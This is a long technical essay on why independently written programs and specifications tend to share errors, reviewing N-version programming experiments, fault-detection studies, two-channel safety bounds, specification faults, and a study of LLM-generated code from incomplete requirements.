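Suppose again that each method has a difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere. If both methods have the same hard inputs, the versions fail together on one in ten thousand inputs, as before. If the methods have no hard inputs in common, the versions never fail together. The joint failure rate matches the independent figure of one in a million only if the methods share one in a hundred of their hard inputs, so even a modest overlap puts the rate well above that figure.

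Using two methods is still likely to help if they are about equally reliable. Because the average of (θA − θB)² can't be negative, E[θA·θB] is at most the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. This means that a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of the rates for two A versions and for two B versions. But if B is much less reliable than A, a mixed pair can fail together more often than two A versions. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that the result doesn't extend to majority votes among three versions, where mixing methods can reduce reliability.

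Evidence for negative covariance is thin. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the launch interceptor data and a negative one from an experiment in which researchers planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call the second case "rather a contrived one". Bishop describes a clearer mechanism in reactor protection software. A fault in one program could only turn a 0 into a 1, and a fault in a similar function of the other program could only turn a 1 into a 0. Since the correct value is the same for both programs, these faults could never make both wrong at once. This was luck, since a developer could hardly have planned it without knowing about the faults.

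### Code and specification as two methods

Writing code and writing a specification are two different methods in this sense. A specification of sorting has no loop to get wrong, so θB, for the specification, is close to 0 on the inputs where coding slips matter, and so is the product θA·θB. But if a client wants customers sorted by surname and both writers assume first names, θA and θB are both high on almost every list, because the misreading happens before either writer starts work.

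Suppose coding is hard on 1% of inputs, with θA = 0.1 for the program and θB = 0 for the specification, and the requirement is easy to misread on a different 1%, with θA = θB = 0.1. Two separately written programs would then fail together on two inputs in ten thousand, half because of coding slips and half because of misreadings. A program and a specification would be wrong together only because of misreadings, on one input in ten thousand. Replacing the second program with a specification therefore eliminates joint failures from coding slips, but the remaining rate is still fifty times the two in a million that independence predicts.

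People usually accept or reject a whole program rather than its output on one input. The same reasoning works with programming tasks in place of inputs, where θ is now the proportion of people who would misread the requirement for a given task. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a convenient formula for the rate of false agreement. They use it for two language models that judge whether statements are true, but it holds for any two sources of error:

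```
FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2))
```

Here p1 is the proportion of tasks on which the code is wrong, p2 is the proportion on which the specification is wrong, and ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of error. The first term is the rate for independent errors, and the second is the excess due to correlation. FA can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates. Gorbett and colleagues point out that with error rates of 10% and 5%, false agreement is 0.5% if the errors are independent but can be as high as 5%, a tenfold difference at the same accuracies.

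Suppose the code and the specification are each wrong on 10% of tasks. Suppose also that whenever both are wrong, they contain the same misreading, so the code passes the check, and that the code fails whenever only one is wrong.

| | Independent errors | Both wrong on 8% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 88% |
| Only one wrong | 18% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 8% |
| Code accepted | 82% | 96% |
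| Share of accepted code that is wrong | 1.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the rate of false agreement divided by the rate of acceptance, which is 1/82 for independent errors and 8/96 when the code and specification are both wrong 8% of the time. Without any check, 10% of the code would be wrong. Checking against the specification exposes nine out of ten faulty programs if errors are independent, but only two out of ten with 8% joint errors. In that second case, the share of wrong code among accepted programs is still 8.3%.

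If two writers are each wrong on 10% of tasks and both wrong on 8%, their errors have a correlation of about 0.78. This is high, but it can occur without any contact between the writers. It would arise if one requirement in eight misled 80% of its readers and everyone understood the rest. The average reader would then be wrong on 10% of tasks (0.8/8), and two separate readers would both be wrong on 8% (0.64/8).

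We can't tell from the pass rate whether the errors are correlated. In the table, code passes more often when they are, but a pass rate of 96% could also come from two writers who err independently on about 2% of tasks each. Only about 0.04% of the accepted code would then be wrong. At the same pass rate, the share of accepted code that is wrong can therefore differ by a factor of almost 200.

The example is pessimistic because it assumes that two writers who both misread a requirement will misread it the same way. If a requirement had three equally tempting wrong readings and each writer picked one independently, only a third of the cases where both were wrong would pass, and 2.9% of the accepted code would be wrong instead of 8.3%. But many requirements have only one tempting wrong reading. For example, "over $50" refers to the total either before or after discounts, so two people who both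 get it wrong will agree.

Lower correlation isn't worth having if the specification writer makes too many more errors. If a programmer is wrong on 10% of tasks, a specification writer who is wrong on only 2%, always on tasks the programmer also gets wrong, produces 2% false agreement. A writer whose errors are independent of the programmer's but who is wrong on 30% of tasks produces 3%, and also causes much correct code to be rejected.

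### Combining different ways of finding faults

The same mathematics applies to checks on a single program. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) defines difficulty for each fault instead of each input, with θA(i) as the chance that technique A misses fault i. If two people apply the same technique separately, they both miss a random fault with probability E[θA²], which is more than independence predicts whenever some faults are harder to find than others. Two different techniques both miss it with probability E[θA·θB], which can be less than independence predicts.

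They illustrated this with data from an experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters trained students either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it. Each student then examined two simulated signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. After some exclusions, 27 code checkers and 36 testers remained. The table gives the average share of faults missed.

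| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| A checker and a tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| A checker and a tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In both programs, a checker and a tester together missed fewer faults than two people using the same technique. In Program 2 they also missed fewer than they would have if their misses were independent, because the two techniques tended to miss different faults. For example, 15% of the checkers missed one particular fault in that program, but 94% of the testers did. Some of the planted faults involved labels that tell the software which way trains may cross a section of track. Checkers missed 70% of these faults and 33% of the others, while testers missed 29% and 55%.

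No student used both techniques, so Littlewood and colleagues calculated the figures for pairs by multiplying the two miss rates for each fault and averaging the results. This assumes a checker and a tester work separately, which may not hold in a real company. The data are weak evidence that a pair of techniques misses fewer faults than it would if their misses were independent, because each program had only eight faults and the covariance was slightly positive in one program and negative in the other. The evidence that combining techniques is better than repeating one is stronger, since the advantage appeared in both programs and the theory predicts it for techniques of similar strength.

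The experimenters treated the specification as correct. They knew what counted as a fault because they had planted the faults themselves, and chose ones that either technique could in principle detect. Neither group could have detected a mistake in the signalling rules that the students learned. In the model, both techniques are certain to miss such a fault, so θA = θB = 1. If one fault in ten were like this, a checker and a tester would together miss about 26% of the faults in Program 2 instead of 17.9%, and no further technique that relied on the same rules could bring the figure below 10%.

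### A channel that may be perfect

In one arrangement, engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a safety system with two channels, either of which can make the plant safe, as at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Sizewell B's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it contains no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design is free of faults.

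Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, meaning an occasion when the system has to act. Let pB be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The whole system fails only if both channels do. If B is perfect, this never happens. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that it fails every time A fails. This gives:

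```
P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ pA × pB
```

We can multiply the chance that A fails on a demand by the chance that B is imperfect to bound the chance that both fail, because B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands at once. A failure of A suggests that the current demand is hard, but a perfect B can handle hard demands, and the bound already counts an imperfect B as failing. If A fails once in a thousand demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is one failure of both in 100,000 demands.

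In this model, a "perfect" channel never violates the critical safety properties, and the calculation assumes that those properties are the right ones. The model seems to suit verified code, since a machine-checked proof is strong evidence that a simple program has no faults. However, Littlewood and Rushby distinguish perfection from having a valid proof, because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be flawed.

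They deal with this possibility by adding a term. Assessors don't know pA and pB exactly, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing, for example, the assessors may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B as well. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into one probability, C, and assume that if a shared fault exists, the system fails on every demand:

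```
P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB
```

PA and PB are the assessors' estimates for the two channels after setting aside the shared doubts. With C at one in 100,000 and the earlier figures for the channels, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. Improving the channels doesn't help much beyond this point. If PA and PB both improve to one in 10,000, their product becomes a thousand times smaller, but the bound falls only by half because C makes up nearly all of what remains.

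The value of C is a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby took it from a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common causes of failure, and thought much smaller values might be defensible. They had in mind a few top-level safety requirements that many engineers had examined in detail. For a function written from a one-sentence request, the chance of a shared misreading is surely far higher than one in 100,000, and although a proof can reduce PB, it has no effect on C.

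An incident that Littlewood and Rushby describe shows that such faults also occur in carefully engineered systems. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that supplied them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the one that the system rated healthier was meant to send the commands. Both had known faults, and the one rated healthier could not send anything. A separate device could produce a low-fuel warning, but the flight warning computer discarded it unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace the problem to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health, which appeared in the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer, so the same mistake affected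 both the pumping and the backup warning.

### Why testing cannot establish independence

Nobody can assume that separately written programs fail independently, and testing can't establish it for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli (1991) explain why in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Aircraft and other life-critical systems may require a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a flight of one to ten hours. Testing a single system directly to that level would take over a million years, and testing ten thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

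When several versions of a program vote, a very low estimate of the system's failure rate depends on assuming that the versions fail independently. Suppose there are three versions, and each fails once in a million runs, a rate testers can measure. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Without assuming independence, testers can conclude from the measured rates only that the chance of a system failure in an hour is between zero and about 1%.

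To narrow that range, the testers have to know how often each pair of versions fails together. Write E1, E2 and E3 for the failures of the three versions on a given run. Then:

```
P(system fails) = P(E1 and E2) + P(E1 and E3) + P(E2 and E3)
                  − 2·P(E1 and E2 and E3)
```

The probability that any two versions fail together is at most P(system fails). If a system fails with a probability below 10⁻⁹, each pair must therefore fail together with a probability below 10⁻⁹, and measuring a rate that low takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli allowed that someone might find a way to calculate the answer from quantities that are easier to measure, but they saw no sign of one and thought it very unlikely.

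A long test can show no joint failures even when versions do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting a hundred years covers 876,000 hours and has about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions are independent and estimate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the real rate is about 10⁻⁷, more than 300 times higher. Experiments can never confirm independence for the most reliable systems, although experiments like Knight and Leveson's could refute it because their programs failed often enough for joint failures to show up.

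Independence is easier to test in everyday software, because its specifications and code are wrong far more often. If each is wrong on 10% of tasks, a trial with 200 tasks would produce about 2 joint errors if the errors were independent and about 16 if both were wrong on 8% of tasks, a difference that would be easy to detect. The obstacle is finding an oracle, a way to determine the right answers. Butler and Finelli treat software as correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, so they can count failures without asking whether the specification is right. To count the tasks on which the code and the specification are both wrong, someone must establish the right answer from the intent, without relying on either of them.

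## Checks that programmers wrote from the specification

In theory, a specification should share fewer errors with a program than a second program would, because whoever writes the specification doesn't have to solve the programming problem. *The use of self checks and voting in software error detection* (Leveson, Cha and colleagues, 1990) reports the closest test of this with human programmers. The team, which included the researchers behind the launch interceptor experiment, compared checks that people had written from a specification with voting among separately written programs.

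A self check, now usually called an assertion, is code inside a program that tests the program's work as it runs and reports an error if something is wrong. Like a postcondition, it states something that should be true, but it checks this only for the input the program is currently handling. It can go anywhere in the program, including the middle of a calculation.

Twenty-four programmers, each working alone, first wrote checks using only the requirements. Each then received an existing program for the same requirements and added checks to it. The programs came from the launch interceptor experiment, so the researchers already knew nearly all their faults from the million-input test. Leveson presented preliminary results in December 1986. According to the summary of her talk in NASA's *Proceedings of Eleventh Annual Software Engineering Workshop* (1986), the participants were graduate students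 and there were eight programs, an average of three students per program.

The students wrote their first checks before they saw any code, so they could not have copied the code's errors. If one of these checks accepted a wrong result because it shared a mistake with the program, either the specification had caused the mistake or two people had made it separately.

### What the students found

According to NASA's summary, the students found twenty faults, four with checks written from the specification and eight by reading the code. The summary doesn't break down the other eight, but they presumably came from checks that the students wrote after seeing the code. Six of the twenty faults were new, meaning that the million-input test had missed them. These numbers are preliminary counts, not detection rates. The 1990 paper also reports that checks based on the specification alone were less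 effective than those checks combined with others based on the code.

The 24 people's checks found only four faults, but this shows that people who write checks don't always repeat the programmers' mistakes. The faults were also hard to find, since the original testing had missed them.

Checks do much better against easier faults. *Dynamic assertion testing of flight control software* describes an experiment in which assertions would have detected 87% of the "typical errors" that the experimenters put into a program. The experimenters chose those errors, whereas the faults in the launch interceptor programs had survived earlier testing. A high detection rate on planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how many of the faults that remain after testing a check will find.

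### Why a check can find what a vote misses

The study's most surprising result is that a few students with self checks found faults that comparing 28 programs on a million inputs had missed. Leveson and colleagues attribute this to the checks' access to the values a running program holds partway through a calculation, whereas a vote uses only the final results.

The straight-line mistake from the launch interceptor programs shows how this could work. Suppose that one of the fifteen conditions is true if any three consecutive points are in line. A program measures the angle at the middle point and tests whether it is zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. A student might add a check based on area, since three points in line form a triangle with no area:

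```
inLine := equal(angleAt(q, p, r), 0);

area := abs((q.x - p.x)*(r.y - p.y) - (r.x - p.x)*(q.y - p.y)) / 2;
if equal(area, 0) and not inLine then
    report('missed a straight line');
```

For the points (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees, so the program sets `inLine` to false. The area is zero, so the check reports an error.

Suppose that the input has 100 points, and therefore 98 runs of three consecutive points. The program misses a line at points 10 to 12 but recognises another at points 40 to 42, where the path doubles back on itself and the angle is zero. The program therefore correctly sets the condition to true. Every final result is correct, so a vote among any number of versions finds no error, but the check still reports the one at points 10 to 12.

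Even if the program gets the whole condition wrong, the error may not reach the output. The 241 results that Knight and Leveson compared are computed from the fifteen conditions and don't include the conditions themselves. If the rule for a pair requires only one condition to be true, and the program correctly finds that one is, the table entry is true even if the program got the other condition wrong.

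Comparing the versions' internal states instead of their outputs would not solve this. One version may measure angles and another areas, so they have no common intermediate values to compare. Requiring them to compute the same values in the same order would make a comparison possible but remove most of the differences that make a second version useful. To write a check, a programmer only has to know something that must be true of a value in the program being checked, so no matching value in another program is needed.

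According to NASA's summary, the students' work allowed more comprehensive strategies for choosing test cases. These probably helped too, so access to internal state may not be the whole explanation.

The new faults probably caused few failures. If one of them had made a version's output wrong during the million-input test, the comparison would have exposed it unless the other programs were wrong in the same way. A fault that causes no failures in a million random inputs very likely causes fewer than about three per million. Such a fault could still matter if the program later receives different kinds of input, or if another programmer reuses the intermediate value for something else.

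### Why most checks were weak

Leveson and colleagues found great differences in how well individual programmers designed checks. Because of such differences, a clean result from one person is weaker evidence that a program is right than it would be if everyone were equally able. Suppose a program has ten faults and every checker has a 20% chance of finding each one. A checker then finds two on average and has about an 11% chance of finding none. Now suppose that half of all checkers have a 40% chance of finding each fault and the other half never find any. The average is still two, but a randomly chosen checker has about a 50% chance of finding none.

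Some checks could have detected an error but were in the wrong place. In the straight-line example, a student might put the area check inside the branch that runs when the program has found a line, so the check would never run on the lines the program misses. To place a check well, its author has to know where the program makes its decisions, and the specification doesn't contain this information.

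The checks also raised many false alarms, reporting errors that didn't exist. A check is a small program and can have faults of its own. For example, a student might require the area to be exactly zero whenever the program reports a line. Rounding can leave a tiny area even when the points lie on a line, so this check would sometimes reject a correct result. As with a failed proof, an alarm shows only that the check and the program disagree.

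False alarms are especially troublesome when the program is reliable. An average launch interceptor program fails on 702 inputs per million. Suppose a check detects all of these failures but also raises a false alarm on one correct run in a thousand. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms per million inputs, so only about 41% of its alarms will be real. For a program that fails on 10 inputs per million, the share falls to 1%, and whoever investigates the alarms will soon start to ignore them.

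Adding checks can also damage the program. According to NASA's summary, the students introduced new faults when they inserted their checks, which Leveson said was to be expected whenever someone adds code. For instance, a check that computes an angle could divide by zero when two points coincide, stopping a program that would otherwise have given the right answer.

### What seeing the code added

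Leveson's preliminary figures give two reasons to let a checker see the code. One is that code-based checks can test values that the specification doesn't mention. The specification requires a test of whether points are in line, but only someone who has read the program knows that it has a variable called `inLine` and measures the angle at the middle point. The other is that students had to work out what each part of the program did before deciding what to check, and sometimes they found the fault that way, without running anything.

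The students always saw the code second, after they had spent time thinking about the requirements, so part of their improvement between the stages may come from practice rather than from seeing the code. A group that spent the same extra time on the specification would have been a useful comparison.

Still, the result complicates the advice that a checker should never look at the code. A checker who does look may take the code's behaviour as the definition of what is right, as the language models in Rovai's trials appear to have done. But the students had already settled on a reading of the requirements when they opened the program, so they could use the code to decide where to look while still using the specification to decide what was right. A team could get much of the same protection by having its checkers write down the expected behaviour before they see the code, and change those first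 checks only for a reason found in the requirements.

It is less clear how well this would work for misread requirements. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson described were mathematical mistakes, and a reader who knows that 180 degrees also makes a straight line can see that the program is wrong. In the free shipping example, a reader who sees `subtotal > 50` might wonder whether the owner meant the total before or after discounts, but the code might equally make the wrong reading seem natural. Counting the faults that students found doesn't show how often they read faulty code and accepted it.

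The students also had no stake in the programs, because other people had written them. In her talk, Leveson asked whether the original programmers would have written better checks because they knew the code better, and her group planned to study this. A program's author has an advantage in placing checks, but is also most likely to repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault.

### Checks compared with voting and other techniques

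The self checks in the 1990 study found rare faults that voting had missed, but many detected nothing or raised false alarms, so the study doesn't show that checks are better than voting in general. According to the launch interceptor figures, comparing two randomly chosen versions would have exposed at least 98% of failures, without anyone having to think of the right property to check.

In *On the effectiveness of run-time checks*, Van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla (2005) tested checks on required properties of outputs, using programs from a contest that had produced thousands for the same specifications. The checks worked best on unreliable programs. On more reliable programs, they helped relatively little compared with running multiple versions, which costs more.

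A likely reason is that bad programs often produce absurd outputs, while good programs fail by producing plausible ones. A check that the shipping fee is either $0 or $6 will catch a program that charges −$40, but not one that ships the discounted $60 order free, because $0 is a permissible fee. Only a check that relates the fee to the discounted total would catch that error, and someone who has misread the requirement won't write one. The contest study covered only outputs, so it doesn't contradict the finding that checks on internal values can expose faults that voting misses.

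Voting also supplies an answer to use when one version fails, whereas a check only reports that something is wrong. A recovery block gets an answer by switching to a second program. At the same 1986 workshop, Knight proposed a method that needs no second program. He called it data diversity, and it involves changing the input slightly and running the same program again. For the launch interceptor programs, this meant replacing a data point with a random point from a small circle around it. The method worked well for some faults and poorly for others. It suits faults that affect only a narrow range of inputs, such as an error at a boundary. It helps little with a misread requirement, because an order for $60.10 with a $15 discount ships free for the same wrong reason as the $60 order.

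In later work from Irvine, *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, Shimeall and Leveson (1991) compared assertions and voting with testing, code reading and static data-flow analysis on a set of separately written programs. Static data-flow analysis looks for problems such as a variable that the program uses before setting it. Code reading here meant stepwise abstraction, in which a reader works out what small pieces of a program do and combines these into a description of the whole. A thesis on the same five techniques, *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, adds that the readers worked from code without comments, so they could not rely on the programmer's account of what the program was meant to do.

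The thesis found that most of the detected faults were each found by only one of the five techniques, so replacing one technique with another would have missed some faults while finding others. The thesis was particularly critical of voting among untested programs, finding that it might not improve the chance of a correct result enough for systems where reliability matters. It concluded that voting is not a substitute for testing.

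## When the shared document is wrong or leaves something out

Knight and Leveson did not think their specification had caused the shared faults, and they had corrected it before giving it to the students. Many projects start from a worse document. Bishop writes that similar faults were common in the early N-version experiments and were caused mainly by the specifications.

In one of those experiments, which Gmeiner and Voges reported in 1980, programmers worked from one specification to write three programs, in three languages, for shutting down a nuclear reactor. By Bishop's figures, the experimenters found 104 faults, 12 of them due to the specification. By the end of acceptance testing, they had removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only 2 of the 12 that came from the specification. A likely reason is that testers take their expected outputs from the specification too. They can catch a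 programmer's mistake in following it, but where it leaves something out they have to guess, just as the programmer did.

### Writing the specification more than once

In an experiment published in 1983, Kelly and Avizienis had the same problem specified in English, in a semi-formal design language called PDL, and in OBJ, a formal language that defines operations by equations. Knight and Leveson report 21 related faults in the 18 programs written from these documents, but don't divide the faults by cause. They point out that one person wrote all three specifications, so "independence was syntactic only". Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, likewise describes the three as "derived together".

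If that author had misunderstood the problem, all three documents would probably have contained the misunderstanding. The design can still test the effect of the notation. An author can write "orders over $50" in English without deciding which total it refers to, but an equation needs a variable, so the author has to choose one, though the choice may be wrong. Bishop interprets the experiments that used several specifications as showing that relatively formal notations reduced faults from ambiguity and incompleteness. He is less sure that routinely using several specifications is worthwhile, partly because they may not be equivalent.

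The programs in this experiment were poor. On 100 inputs, which may have been deliberately difficult, a single program failed 27% of the time and a group of three failed 20% of the time, according to Knight and Leveson. The small improvement looks like evidence of shared errors, but it is weak evidence. If three programs each fail on 27% of inputs and their failures are independent, two or more of them fail together on about 18%:

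```
3 × 0.27² − 2 × 0.27³ = 0.179
```

Voting doesn't help much when each program is wrong so often. The better evidence of shared errors is the 21 related faults.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues had different authors independently write two specifications in a formal language, then used mathematical techniques to check that the two were consistent before anyone went on to the next step. In the shipping example, one author might write that the fee is zero exactly when `subtotal > 50`, and the other that it is zero exactly when `subtotal - discount > 50`. A tool that searches for orders where the two rules differ would find the $60 order with the $15 discount, and someone could ask the owner about it before any code exists.

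Knight and Leveson report that this comparison detected faults in the specifications, which the team then repaired, but they don't say how many. The comparison could not have detected an error that both authors made, and neither could the later tests, in which the researchers relied on agreement between two programs.

Avizienis expected that writing two specifications independently in two formal languages, and testing them against each other, would make specifications more dependable than they were in 1990. That seems likely for errors that only one author makes, but he presented it as a prospect, not a measured result.

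### Three teams and one customer

In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), whose main paper Bishop led, almost all the remaining faults came from the specification because the programmers made so few mistakes of their own. Simcox (1988) describes the project's design in *Software Fault Tolerance*. A British safety organisation acted as the customer and specified a system for shutting down a reactor when its power rose too high. Teams in England, Finland and Norway each wrote a program. The English team worked informally from the customer's document, while the other two teams first translated it into a formal language called X-SPEC. The English and Finnish teams programmed in Fortran, and the Norwegians in assembly language.

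All three programs passed the same acceptance tests. The researchers then compared the programs' outputs on about 600,000 inputs and investigated every disagreement, a method known as back-to-back testing. Of the seven faults they found, six came from ambiguities or errors in the customer's specification and one came from the formal specification. The only programming faults were two that the teams introduced while correcting these seven.

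Five of the seven faults occurred in one version each, because the programmers had interpreted the document differently. The other two each occurred in two versions, the Finnish and the Norwegian. Those were the teams that had used X-SPEC, so the translation may have led them to the same reading. But with only two faults and three possible pairs of teams, this could easily be chance.

The comparison exposed these faults because at least one version always differed from the rest. It could not have exposed a misreading that all three teams shared, and the project did have one such error. The faulty shared document was the acceptance test, which caused a common fault in the finished programs that the researchers had regarded as perfect. Bishop reports that the fault was found only when a follow-up project compared these programs with another set of corrected programs.

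The follow-up project also measured how often pairs of faults caused failures on the same input. It used early versions of the English and Finnish programs, with 15 and 13 known faults, which gave 195 pairs. Simcox reports that about 80% of the pairs caused independent or nearly independent failures, and nearly 15% caused simultaneous ones. Bishop traces most of the strongly dependent pairs to problems in the requirements specification, and the "or" logic discussed earlier explains some of the others.

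### Twenty programs for NASA

The largest of these experiments with a published analysis of its specification faults is the NASA-led one, which produced 20 versions. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports that sixty programmers from four universities took part. Forty wrote the programs in pairs, and twenty new programmers took over for a second round of testing and correction. Each program had to read an aircraft's accelerometers, work out which had failed, and calculate the aircraft's acceleration from the rest.

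The English specification caused a lot of trouble. According to Bishop, each team asked an average of 150 questions. The organisers sent out clarifications and amendments while the teams worked, and added them to the specification before the second round. That round used about 1,200 tests, and a final round used more than 900,000.

Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, include an analysis, written with several colleagues, of the faults that tended to make versions fail together. Sorting these faults by main cause gives:

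| Main cause | Faults |
|---|---|
| Poor communication of the requirements | 5 |
| Lack of knowledge | 10 |
| Incomplete analysis | 11 |

Communication problems included ambiguities and omissions in the specification and confusing answers to questions. They were the main cause of about a fifth of the 26 faults, and a main or secondary cause of 11, or about two fifths.

These shares understate the specification's effect, because the most widespread fault came from it. Fifteen of the 20 programs did not calculate certain values for sensors that had already failed when the input arrived. Vouk and McAllister blame an unclear and possibly ambiguous passage in the specification, together with the programmers' limited knowledge of the field.

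With a fault this common, comparing the programs' outputs works much better than voting. Suppose someone picks three of the 20 programs at random and runs them on an input where all 15 faulty programs give the same wrong answer. The vote will be wrong in 86% of such groups, because most of the programs in them are faulty. But 59% of the groups contain both correct and faulty programs, so their outputs differ. Anyone who investigates the difference instead of accepting the majority's answer may find the fault.

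Deciding what counts as a specification fault takes judgement. The document told programmers to use only 12 bits of each sensor reading, but eleven programs didn't do this correctly. Vouk and McAllister don't class this as a specification fault, since the instruction was there and the teams could have checked their code against it. Still, about half the teams got the instruction wrong, so a better document might have helped.

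Programs can also give the same wrong answer without sharing a misreading. On some inputs, six programs gave the same wrong estimate of the acceleration, and on others eight gave the same wrong value for the system's status. These agreements came from combinations of different faults. The status had only two possible values, so any programs that got it wrong had to agree.

While inspecting code and outputs in the second round, the analysts also found a fault in the "golden" program that served as the oracle. They added five tests for the function the program had missed.

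The final round found no new faults caused by the specification, although at least 15 other faults had survived until then. This is better evidence than a clean result from ordinary tests, because the test program had its own model of the simulated aircraft's motion and could check the results without relying only on the document the programmers had used. Amending the specification and retesting the programs seems to have worked, at least for the simulated flights.

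*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which appears to cover the same twenty programs, groups the faults differently but reports similar results. Of the 61 distinct faults it lists, seven were similar across versions. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would easily have found them. Only two were difficult, and ambiguities in the specification caused both.

Later experiments did better with a stricter procedure. A coordinator sent all the teams every correction to the specification and checked that they had acted on it. In the UCLA experiment with six languages, Bishop counts only two common faults related to the specification out of 93. One came from illegible text and the other from a failure to respond to a change. The next experiment had no such faults after acceptance testing, and its teams asked an average of 11 questions each. Part of the improvement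 probably came from a better starting document.

### Naur's text formatter

An omission in a problem statement can also carry over into a program and its proof. The best-known example is a short program that Peter Naur published in *Programming by Action Clusters* (1969), with an informal argument that it was correct.

The program receives a text whose words are separated by blanks or newline characters and must arrange it in lines of limited length. It may start a new line only at a blank or newline in the text, and Naur's statement requires that "each line is filled as far as possible". The statement leaves unclear whether several blanks can come between two words, and it includes nothing about how the text ends.

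Naur's program stores the letters of a word until a blank or newline arrives. If the word fits on the current line with a blank before it, the program writes both there. Otherwise it writes the word on a new line. It repeats this until it reaches a word too long for a line.

Take a limit of 10 characters and the text "one two three", with nothing after the last letter:

```
"one", then a blank    0 + 1 + 3 = 4, which fits    writes " one"
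"two", then a blank    4 + 1 + 3 = 8, which fits    writes " two"
"three", then the end  no blank or newline          writes nothing
```

Each sum adds the lengths of the line so far, the blank, and the word, in that order. The output should be "one two" on one line and "three" on the next. Instead, the program writes a single line that begins with an unwanted blank, leaves out the last word, and keeps trying to read more input.

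It took several readers to find these errors. Burt Leavenworth pointed out the unwanted blank in a review in 1970. Ralph London found three more faults in 1971, including the failure to stop, and published a corrected program with a formal proof. In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart described three that London had missed. One was that the program loses the last word if no blank or newline follows it.

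The unwanted blank and the lost word are different kinds of error. Hardly anyone who read the problem statement would think it called for a blank at the start, so this was a slip in the program that Naur missed in his informal argument. But the lost word depends on how the text ends, which the statement leaves out. If every text ends with a blank or a newline, the program loses nothing, and a valid proof can rest on that assumption. The proof doesn't apply to texts that end with a letter, and making it more rigorous can't settle whether people will supply them.

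Running the program on one ordinary sentence would have revealed both errors. Anyone who looked at the output would have known that the last word should be there, even though the problem statement never mentioned the end of the text.

Goodenough and Gerhart also wrote a longer and more careful specification. It introduced a special character to mark the end of the text, and reduced any run of blanks and newlines to a single one. Ten years later, in *On Formalism in Specifications* (1985), Bertrand Meyer showed that the repaired version still had many defects, including ambiguities and contradictions. For instance, it required as many words as possible on each line. With a limit of 10 characters, the text "one two four" can be arranged in two ways:

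```
one two        one
four           two four
```

Each arrangement has two words on one line and one on the other, and the rule doesn't specify which line should be fuller. Most programmers would fill the first line first, so separately written programs would probably produce the same output and nobody would notice the gap in the rule. Meyer recommended writing a formal specification and then using it to write a better English description.

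### When a language model fills the gaps

A programmer who notices a gap can ask about it, as the NASA teams did many times. A language model that receives an incomplete request may choose an answer without asking and write the code. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) measured how much it helps to make people fill the gaps first.

Their 72 participants had all taken courses on requirements, and used ChatGPT-4o to write a Python program for one of two short tasks. One task was to suggest times for a meeting, given a list of the day's events. The other was to decide whether a set of requests could be met with limited resources. The task descriptions were deliberately incomplete. For example, suggested times had to respect "typical working hours", but the description didn't specify them.

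The researchers assigned 24 people to each of three conditions. The first group could start prompting immediately. The second group first filled in a simple template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third group first filled in a longer template that also covered invariants (conditions that must always hold), things the program must never do, edge cases, and rules for choosing between valid results. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

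| | No specification | Simple template | Detailed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tests failed, out of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Failure rate on tests of invariants | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Failure rate on tests for unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Programs that passed every test | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The detailed template nearly halved the number of failures, while the simple one made little difference. The size of the effect is uncertain. The three groups differ clearly when compared directly, but in a model that adjusts for the task, the detailed template's advantage is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The detailed template also named the same kinds of requirement that the researchers used to classify their tests, so it may have directed people to what the tests would check.

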